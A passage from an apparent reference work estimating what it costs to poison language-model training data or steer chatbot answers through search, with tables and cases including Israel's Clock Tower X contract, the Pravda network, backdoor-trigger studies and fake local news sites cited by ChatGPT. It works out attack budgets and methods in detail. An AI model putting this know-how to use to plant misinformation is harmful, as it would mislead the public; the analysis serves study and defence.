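Alber's team put the cost of writing one article at roughly 0.2 to 0.25 cents in the GPT-3.5 era. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven newer models write 5,880 articles for *VEX-Bench*, a benchmark of how hard model-written misinformation is to check, and recorded the costs. A usable article cost 0.13 cents from Grok-4.1-Fast, 0.14 cents from Qwen3.5-Flash and 4.3 cents from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the lowest of these is about four times the list price of 600 output tokens from GPT-6 Luna, perhaps because real requests also include instructions and reasoning. The table uses 0.14 cents.

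It also assumes 53 pages per website, a .com name at $11.17 for one year, and ten minutes of setup per site at $20 an hour. All of it is this reference's own illustration.

| Goal | Inclusion rate | Pages published | Text | Domain names | Setting up sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 0.1% | 1 million | $1,400 | $211,000 | $62,900 | $275,000 |
| | 1% | 100,000 | $140 | $21,100 | $6,290 | $27,500 |
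| | 10% | 10,000 | $14 | $2,110 | $629 | $2,750 |
| Two known brands | 0.1% | 870,000 | $1,220 | $183,000 | $54,700 | $239,000 |
| | 1% | 87,000 | $122 | $18,300 | $5,470 | $23,900 |
| | 10% | 8,700 | $12 | $1,830 | $547 | $2,390 |
| Settled fact | 0.1% | 200 million | $280,000 | $42.2 million | $12.6 million | $55.0 million |
| | 1% | 20 million | $28,000 | $4.22 million | $1.26 million | $5.50 million |
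| | 10% | 2 million | $2,800 | $422,000 | $126,000 | $550,000 |

Pages written for the three goals probably reach the training set at different rates. An average original page in English has roughly a 7% chance of being included within a year, and at that rate the stove maker's total for the Tarnwick pages would be about $3,900. Deduplication would remove a far larger share of twenty million pages repeating one medical claim. The cost gap between the stove and the medical fact is therefore probably wider than the two-hundredfold gap in the table.

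### Where the money goes

Domain names make up about three quarters of every total, and text makes up half a percent. The cost of storage is too small to list, since even 20 million pages at 44 kilobytes each would fit on a single hard disk.

The cost of domain names depends on how many pages each site holds. In 2022, Common Crawl took at most 1,000 pages per crawl from a new domain. If every site held that many and the inclusion rate didn't fall, the stove maker's cost at 10% would drop from $2,750 to $159, about a day's pay at the same $20 an hour. The largest expense would then be paying the person who plans the campaign. For the settled fact at 1%, the total would drop to $318,000, and domain names would still account for 70% of it.

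The table leaves out links because their price varies so much, but its figures can be used to estimate the most they are worth. Suppose links from established sites raise a domain's inclusion rate from 1% to 10%. One linked domain would then get as much text included, on average, as ten unlinked ones. An unlinked domain costs about $14.60, including its text and set-up, so the links to one domain are worth at most the cost of the nine domains they replace, or about $130.

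The total for the stove maker is about $25,000 for 189 domains, and a hiking magazine might link to some of them for free. The total for the medical fact is nearly $5 million for 37,700 domains. It's hard to see where that many domains would get useful links at any price, since links from other new sites add almost nothing to a domain's rank.

The known brand has the lowest total only because the change is smaller. The total covers a shift of 11.2 percentage points in a small base model, or about $2,100 per point at a 1% inclusion rate. After fine-tuning, 2.3 points remained, which raises the figure to about $10,400 per point, if the remaining shift was more than noise. Graf and colleagues also got their result by repeating 40 short texts hundreds of times each. The estimate assumes this is equivalent to 870 different articles, though varied articles might well work better. Flipping the model's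 answer would take an estimated 5,000 to 45,000 surviving pages.

### Four million captured pages

A government or a large company could afford $5.5 million, but it would also face the separate problem of getting enough distinct pages through the crawler and the filters.

If 5% of captured pages pass the filters, matching 200,000 existing mentions takes 4 million captured pages, about a hundred times the 40,000 English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl by November 2025. At that pass rate, the inclusion rate can't exceed 5% even if the crawler fetches every page, which rules out the cheapest row of the table and raises the minimum cost to $1.1 million.

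One English-language site is a small benchmark, though. In a blog post, *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and counted 1.97 million documents from 2024. The same domains had supplied about 880,000 documents in 2020, before the English Pravda site existed in its present form, so the list probably includes older sites. The count may also include the same page several times. Even so, 4 million is only about twice the 2024 count, and the spam cluster of October 2017 got 56 million pages into a single crawl.

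The crawl has plenty of room, too. *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports 636 million new addresses, and 4 million would be 0.6% of them. The number of sites would stand out more, because 20 million pages at 53 per site need about 377,000 domains, equal to 1% of the registered domains in that crawl.

Even with unlimited money, it would probably be hard to make the pages varied enough and to keep them from being noticed. The Pravda sites cover all the news, while these 4 million pages would all have to make the same false claim in words different enough to survive deduplication. The largest set of documents that Slocum's team used for a single claim was 40,000, again a hundredth of the number needed. At some point most new pages become near copies of old ones, and further spending adds little to the training set. Common Crawl's engineers also began looking for clusters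 of that size after 2017.

Matching the number of existing mentions may not be enough, since Churina and colleagues found that most answers flipped only when false statements outnumbered true ones nine to one. In pretraining from scratch, that ratio would require 36 million captured documents, of which 1.8 million would survive. At a 1% inclusion rate, the total would be about $50 million.

### Five dollars, sixty dollars and a hundred dollars

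The published estimates of $5, $60 and under $100 for poisoning a model all come from real calculations, but none is the cost of changing a chatbot's answer.

The $5 and $100 figures come from the same study and use the same price, a quarter of a cent per article. The $5 covers the 2,000 vaccine articles that Alber's team used, and the $100 covers the 40,000 projected for Llama 2's larger training set. In the sentence TechSpot quotes, the team accurately says the articles would cost that much "to generate", but other people tend to omit that qualifier when they repeat the figure.

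The $5 bought a modest increase in harmful text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, calls the whole process low-cost and technically simple, which is fair for researchers who can edit the dataset themselves.

NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, wrote in a summary that the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. The team can't have done this to GPT-4, because outsiders can't pretrain it, and the Llama 2 figure was a projection.

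The same articles cost far more when publishing is included. At a 1% inclusion rate and the table's other assumptions, getting 2,000 articles into a training set costs about $55,000, and getting 40,000 in costs about $1.1 million.

The $60 in the study by Carlini and colleagues buys a year's control of the lapsed domains behind 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets. Getting into the dataset costs nothing extra, because the addresses are already listed there. But the buyer can change only the pictures and can't add text for a model to learn from, because the captions are fixed in the dataset's index. Across the ten datasets in the study, $1,000 bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally cheaper to attack because more of their domains had lapsed.

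Getting 250 documents into a training set, the number Souly and colleagues used, costs about $6,900 on the table's assumptions at a 1% inclusion rate. Their documents only make the model produce gibberish after a secret phrase.

Huang and colleagues make the related claim that misinformation costs 3 to 169 times as much to verify as to generate. They had an AI agent fact-check the generated articles with web searches. An article from Qwen3.5-Flash cost 0.14 cents to write and 20.7 cents to check.

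That comparison also leaves out publishing. Putting the same article online costs about 27.5 cents, including its share of a domain name and the set-up work, which is more than it costs to check. But if each domain holds 1,000 pages, a page costs 1.6 cents to put online and 13 times as much to check. A developer would also have to check honest pages, because it can't tell in advance which pages somebody planted.

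### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the famous brand's total of $23,900 at a 1% inclusion rate. Each row changes one assumption, except the last three, which assume that planted text must make up 0.001% of the training set and vary the size of that set. These totals are also this reference's own calculations.

| Changed assumption | Total | Compared with $23,900 |
|---|---|---|
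| Text from Gemini 3.1 Pro | $27,600 | 1.15 times |
| 1,000 pages per domain | $1,400 | one seventeenth |
| Inclusion rate of 10% | $2,390 | one tenth |
| Inclusion rate of 0.1% | $239,000 | 10 times |
| A flip instead of a shift | $138,000 to $1.24 million | 6 to 52 times |
| Share matters, 5.9 trillion tokens | $2.7 million | 113 times |
| Share matters, 15 trillion tokens | $6.9 million | 287 times |
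| Share matters, 30 trillion tokens | $13.8 million | 575 times |

The price of text barely affects the total. It could rise somewhat for the medical falsehood because models refuse many such requests. When Huang and colleagues asked directly for a fabricated article, the models complied only 32% of the time. But even if every refusal cost as much as an article, the text for the settled fact would cost about $88,000 at a 1% inclusion rate, out of a total of more than $5 million.

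The total depends more on whether the number of articles or their share of the training data matters than on anything else in the table. If the share matters, and the target is 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens, the stove maker would need 250,000 surviving articles, the same as the famous brand. The medical fact would also need 250,000, up from 200,000. Each goal would cost about $6.9 million, and no small manufacturer would try it. The experiments on base models suggest that the number matters, which is the main reason to take the cheap rows in the table seriously.

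The makers of the best-known chatbots don't disclose the size of their training sets, so any figure for them is a guess. Among documented models, Olmo 3 trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens in 2025. Reflection's 2026 report lists 6.7 trillion tokens of filtered general English web text alone. If only the count matters, the stove maker and the famous brand can ignore these sizes.

Changing a settled fact costs more with a bigger corpus either way, because the corpus contains more pages about the fact. TechSpot reports that the 60 medical topics appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. If the same share held for the 3.15 billion documents selected for Olmo 3's web data, an average topic would appear in about 2.4 million of them, 12 times the 200,000 assumed here. Matching that number would cost about $65 million at a 1% inclusion rate. This estimate is probably too high, because The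 Pile has an unusually large amount of medical literature, but 200,000 looks low for a current model.

Changing a settled fact could cost less if the false text reaches an existing model through an update. When Churina and colleagues trained existing models on nothing but false statements, the models' preferences visibly moved after about 1,000 steps. That took roughly 100,000 tokens spread over 52 facts, or about three 600-token articles per fact. To get the same effect, a developer's update would have to contain almost no true text on the subject. An ordinary web crawl wouldn't meet that condition for a well-known medical fact, but it might for a subject that few people write about.

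The table leaves out the cost of overcoming post-training because nobody knows what it is. Increasing the brand's dose a hundredfold would cost about $2.4 million at the table's prices, but a hundredfold increase made no measurable difference after fine-tuning in the largest model Graf and colleagues trained.

More text did help in the triggered attack that Hu and colleagues studied. After post-training, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time with 2,500 planted documents and 20% of the time with 200 times as much planted text. Larger models kept more of the effect. Nobody has found the same for an untriggered preference in a large model. Whether the famous brand gets anything for its $23,900 depends mostly on how the developer post-trains the model, which the brand can't find out before it pays.

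## Who has paid for this and what they got

By the estimates above, a famous brand could spend about $23,900 to plant enough text to shift a small base model's answers. The largest budget on public record, a reported $46.5 million, is roughly two thousand times that. Israel's government has committed it to Clock Tower X, an American consultancy, for a campaign that includes trying to change what chatbots tell Americans about Israel.

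Russian networks, American political operators and marketing agencies have tried the same thing with smaller or secret budgets. Nearly all the documented results come from live search, and there is very little evidence that any of these buyers has changed an answer the model learned in training.

### What Israel's contract covers

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, owns Clock Tower X. Its contract dates from 8 September 2025, according to *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), an article that YAC News, a small outlet, drafted with help from Claude. The terms are public because American law requires people who try to influence the public for a foreign government to register and file their contracts. Clock Tower X's June filing (2026) names its client as the advertising network Havas, which works for the Israeli government.

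The contract calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations" and a lot of ordinary publicity. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, reported the terms of the first $6 million. At least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on TikTok, YouTube, podcasts and similar outlets, and people had to see it at least 50 million times a month. The firm also had to place messages with Salem Media Network, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) also reports text messages and digital advertising. None of these accounts gives a separate price for the chatbot work, so it could be a small part of the total.

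Even the total is a little uncertain. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) lists three phases, which the investigative outlet Drop Site News had added up:

| Phase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four months from September 2025 | $6 million |
| Expansion in December 2025 | $9 million |
| Seven monthly payments, April to October 2026 | $31.5 million |

These come to $46.5 million only if the $9 million was in addition to the earlier $6 million. NoonPost describes the programme as growing from $6 million to $9 million, which would make the total $40.5 million. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* supports the higher total, because it describes a later contract for $6 million plus a $3 million advertising budget. Axios reported in April that Israel had paid $9 million so far, which fits the lower total better.

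For the chatbot work, Parscale's team built about ten websites, including Paxpoint, Allyvia and Fact Signal. Each promotes one theme, such as Israel's wish for peace or the benefits of its alliance with the United States. Market Brew, a search company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped design the sites. The team also built an imitation AI platform, tested which pages it drew on, and found that well-sourced, tightly organised pages with a factual tone did best.

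Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade AI systems directly, and that the aim is to make a client's information easier to retrieve when someone asks a question. Going by his account, the people doing the work seem to have designed the sites mainly for search, although headlines about the contract mention training chatbots.

Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the sites were meant to influence search results and chatbots. He said the firm was correcting false claims and had disclosed everything the law requires. His team told Axios it was "seeing success" but declined to share data.

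### How much reached the training data

In an investigation published on 28 July 2026, Drop Site looked for the websites in both Common Crawl and chatbot answers. According to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the article, the journalists had Claude Fable count how often the sites appeared in the archive's monthly snapshots, then checked a sample by hand.

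They found 912 captures between January and June 2026. Paxpoint accounted for 220 of them, Allyvia for 158 and Fact Signal for 108.

The 912 captures across all ten sites exceed the 525 pages estimated to shift a base model, but those 525 all have to support one claim and reach the training set. An original English page that Common Crawl has captured has roughly an 11% to 18% chance of reaching a training mix like Olmo 3's. At those rates, the 912 captures would yield 100 to 160 documents, and Paxpoint's share would be 24 to 40 (this reference's own arithmetic). The real numbers would be lower if some captures are repeat copies of the same page.

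The journalists also asked questions that didn't seem to make the chatbots search. NoonPost reports signs of the network's material in answers from Gemini and Copilot, and in some from Perplexity, a search-based chatbot. It reports no such pattern for ChatGPT or Claude.

This is weak evidence of an effect through training, because a user can't always tell whether a chatbot has searched, and there was little time for a model to be trained and released. Drop Site's count starts in January 2026. If a developer had stopped collecting text that month and taken as long as Meta did to release Llama 3.1, its model would have come out in August, after Drop Site published.

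The difference between Copilot's and ChatGPT's answers also suggests that any effect came through search rather than training. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, and if the version Drop Site tested still used one, planted text in the training data should have affected both chatbots. The models could also have learned the same arguments elsewhere, since Israel's supporters have made them for decades.

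Drop Site's headline, reproduced in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, ends with "It's Working." The article attributes that verdict to disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis. On training, the analysis shows only that the pages are in an archive that developers use.

### What the chatbots cited

Journalists have tested whether chatbots cite the Israeli-funded sites, with mixed results. The last row of the table is about the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that another contractor, Piro, runs with Israeli money.

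| Who tested | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | ChatGPT | None of the sites cited |
| Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | None of the sites cited |
| Drop Site | Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini | Sites cited on American–Israeli cooperation |
| Politico | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Hanover cited repeatedly |

The two tests that found nothing came first, so the sites may have become easier to find by the summer. But each outlet chose its own questions, and none published a citation rate over a large set of questions. Axios ran a single search, using wording from one of the sites.

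In Drop Site's best-known example, Perplexity answered "yes" when asked whether more military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, and listed Allyvia as its top source. Every page on Allyvia carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes it for the State of Israel, but the answer didn't mention this. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini pointed out the Israeli connection when Drop Site asked about the latest news on Paxpoint, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. A spokesperson for Perplexity replied that it provides links so people can read the sources and reach their own conclusions.

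A citation doesn't show that the source changed the answer. Perplexity might have answered "yes" anyway, based on another page. NoonPost suggests the right experiment, which is to ask the same question many times with the source available and many times with it blocked. Nobody seems to have done this for the Israeli sites.

The wording of the question probably helps explain how a new site with a few hundred visitors a month could become a top source on Israel, even though Gaza is one of the most heavily covered subjects on the web. Thousands of pages discuss military aid to Israel, but far fewer focus on whether more cooperation would benefit the United States, so a page written to answer exactly that question has less competition in search.

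Another measure of Clock Tower X's performance under the contract is "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches. Axios notes that 60% of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably in a recent Pew survey, up from 53% a year earlier. With a war going on, that rise is almost no evidence of whether the websites changed anyone's opinion.

### What this costs as a commercial service

Companies don't normally have to disclose what they pay an agency to get them mentioned in chatbot answers. Piro must disclose its price when the client is a foreign government, so its filings are a rare public record of what such work costs.

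404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found two invoices. One, from April 2026, was for $900,000 and covered audience research, scriptwriting, production, distribution planning and evaluation. The other, from June, was $100,000 for two months of work. Politico linked the $100,000 to more than a dozen Hanover Institute articles.

The institute published 124 reports in nine days (Wullman 2026, *124 reports in nine days*). Many have a question as their title, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?", followed by a summary, figures and references. 404 Media ran three of the reports through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed everything except the bibliographies as AI-written.

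If both invoices had paid only for those 124 reports, each report would have cost about $8,100. If the smaller invoice alone had paid for them, and for nothing else, each would have cost about $810. A language model can write a short article for 0.14 cents, so even if these reports were fifty times as long, the text would have cost about seven cents per report. Nearly all the money must have gone on people, planning and other products.

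The main wave of Hanover articles began on 6 August 2026. On 14 August, Politico reported that ChatGPT and Perplexity were citing the site in response to neutral questions about Gaza, the Israeli army and antisemitism. Some Hanover pages had been online since June, so the cited ones may have been more than eight days old, but they were still far too recent to have reached either chatbot through training.

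Piro sells the same kind of service to businesses under the name "AI Story Optimization". It identifies the forums, reviews and publishers that chatbots draw on, publishes material suited to them, then measures the citations and revises. Resonance AI Technology, which Politico connected to Hanover's website, advertises that about 70 articles over six weeks raised the share of questions for which a cybersecurity client appeared in the answer from 14% to 75%. The company measured this itself, and the result could be very different with questions that customers actually ask.

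There is better evidence that the general approach can work. A paper first released in 2023 tested about 10,000 queries and found that adding citations, statistics and quotations to a page made it up to 40% more visible in generated answers, and 37% more visible on Perplexity. NoonPost, which cites the study, rightly warns against treating these figures as fixed rates. Such edits cost very little, and a firm can make them on its existing website.

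A good product page with the weight, test results and sources would therefore be a sensible first purchase for the maker of the Tarnwick 3, long before a million-dollar agency contract. The page would also help human customers.

### The Russian networks

The Pravda network publishes much more than Clock Tower X. Lawfare, a national-security publication, estimates that it has about 150 websites and publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. The network appears designed to dominate search results and get its content into AI models, much more than to attract human readers.

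A state can publish on that scale without a $46.5 million contract. At 20,000 articles a week, a year's text would cost about $1,500 at 0.14 cents each, and 150 .com names would cost about $1,700 (this reference's own arithmetic). The network's real budget must be higher, since somebody has to choose the material and keep the sites running.

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 on plans by the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that Western governments have sanctioned over the Doppelgänger campaign. The plans included wiki-like sites, which a hosting company blocked, and about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At the 27.5 cents used earlier for writing and publishing one page, those pages would cost $55,000, which many medium-sized businesses could afford. That price leaves out the risk of being blocked. A hosting company can take down thousands of pages at once, and any that a crawler hasn't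 yet copied are then worthless to the buyer.

DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl couldn't test whether any model had learned from Pravda pages, so the evidence that these pages affect answers comes from audits of chatbots.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran the most quoted audit in March 2025. It asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact about a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles. *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* (Maxwell, 2025) presented the audit as evidence that Russian propagandists had begun targeting AI models instead of human readers.

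A chatbot that links to a Pravda article most likely found it by searching, although the word "grooming" suggests an effect on training. NewsGuard also chose claims that the network was promoting, so the failure rate for ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine could be much lower.

A false story has an advantage on a subject no one else has covered, as an example from Lawfare shows. After a Russian attack on the city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen, who did not exist. Honest news sites had no reason to write about him until they heard the rumour, so at first anyone who looked up the name would have found only the false story.

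### An audit of data voids

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the non-profit Global Disinformation Index sought out claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites and had little or no mainstream coverage, and turned them into questions. It put these to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with live search, and examined 128 answers from each that dealt with contested or false claims.

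About 70% of each model's answers repeated the claim, but that includes answers that named the Russian source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed. The share of answers that presented the claim as true is a more useful measure.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
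| Presented as true, share of all 128 answers | about 20% | about 34% |

The last row is this reference's own calculation. By that measure the two models differ a good deal, although they look the same by the headline figure.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. The researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. The answers included an unqualified yes, attributions of the claim to the Russian defence ministry with or without a warning, and statements that there was no evidence for it. A journalist who tests a question only once may therefore get a result that a second try would reverse, which is a problem for most of the tests of the Israeli sites.

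GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Tests that count links therefore miss pages Claude read but didn't cite, so the Washington Examiner's failure to get Claude to cite the sites doesn't prove that they had no influence.

The researchers then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched pairs of answers, with and without the list. The excluded sites turned up in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and one of the 34 with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

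That sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. But the result makes sense if other sites had repeated the claims, since a chatbot that can't read the original will read a copy. Blocking a publisher works well, but it is less effective once the story has spread, especially if nobody has published a correction.

### Sixteen stories about one candidate

The American midterm elections of November 2026 showed how little it can take to influence the answers a language model gives after searching the web. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, which asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. In 19 responses, about half the total, ChatGPT cited a network of websites that look like local newspapers.

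The Kalamazoo Beacon published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first and linked to the Beacon. The security firm VisionHeight has identified 37 related sites. NPR couldn't find out who runs them.

Another site, the Ballot Brief, is the work of one man using AI. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75% (quoted in Werdmuller, 2026, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*). Claude at first relied on established non-profit voter guides, but in the Post's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

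Local elections have many data voids. A national newspaper may never compare two House candidates on housing costs, and a local paper that might have done so may have closed. Sixteen articles can then make up much of what a search engine can return on the subject.

Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 states, quite possibly the same one, and reports that researchers think its purpose is to train chatbots to favour certain candidates. Johnson's article appeared on 15 October and the vote was on 3 November, so training would have been too slow to matter, and anyone who wanted to affect that election through a chatbot would have had to rely on live search.

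### Why search is usually cheaper

At this reference's prices, a website with 16 short articles costs about two cents for the text and $14.50 for the domain name and set-up. Thirty-seven such sites would cost about $540. The real operators surely paid more, because somebody had to research the candidates and decide what to publish. By comparison, even the lower estimate for teaching a base model about the Tarnwick 3, at a 7% inclusion rate, was about $3,900.

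Most of the difference comes from the number of pages needed. One page can be enough to change an answer the model finds through search, if the page ranks well and nothing contradicts it. Changing an answer the model learned in training takes hundreds of pages.

A buyer can also see whether a search campaign is working. Piro's method of publishing, measuring and revising depends on getting results within days. Someone who plants text for training has to wait a long time for a new model, and even then can't tell whether the model learned the claim from the planted pages or from somebody else's.

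Targeting search results has drawbacks for the buyer too. A rival can push the page out of the results with a better one, and the page has no effect when the chatbot answers without searching. Chatbots' links also expose the campaign. Journalists found the Israeli and American sites this way, and a chatbot's developer that sees those links can block the domains within a day. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases where low-quality sources reach users and works to reduce them.

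An answer learned in training comes with no link to its source. DFRLab overstates slightly when it argues that the only remedy is a full and very expensive retraining of the model. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, further training on true statements restored the direct answers about capital cities. A developer can also have the chatbot search whenever a given subject comes up. But somebody has to notice the false answer before using either remedy, and an answer that slightly favours one brand of stove may never attract attention without a suspicious source beside it.

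Publishing text to influence a model through its training data makes sense mainly for a patient buyer who wants influence that is hard to trace, though nobody has yet shown that a real campaign achieved this.

### Who can afford what

An individual can afford to promote a new product or an obscure claim. One good page on an existing website may be enough to do it through search. Doing it through training would cost an estimated $2,750 at a 10% inclusion rate or $27,500 at 1%, which a small business and some individuals could afford. The maker of the Tarnwick 3 stove could pay this, but would probably do better to spend the money on getting the stove reviewed, because independent reviews on established sites would help in search straight away and might also reach the training data.

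Shifting a model's preference between two famous brands takes a company's budget, more because the result is uncertain than because of the $23,900 cost. Flipping the answer might cost $138,000 to $1.24 million, about what Israel paid Piro, and post-training could undo most of the effect. Search isn't an easy alternative, because a famous brand's rival has plenty of good pages of its own. A large firm can afford to try both and treat the chatbot work as a small addition to its existing advertising.

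Only a state or a very large company could pay to overturn a settled fact through training. The earlier estimates were $5.5 million to match the existing mentions and about $50 million to outnumber them nine to one. Israel's contract is close to the second figure, so the money is available, but the necessary pages haven't been published so far. Clock Tower X's first contract required about 5,100 pieces of content a month, counting variants of the same piece. At that rate, publishing the 20 million pages behind the $5.5 million estimate would take more than 300 years. The Pravda network would need four to 19 years, even if it wrote about nothing else.
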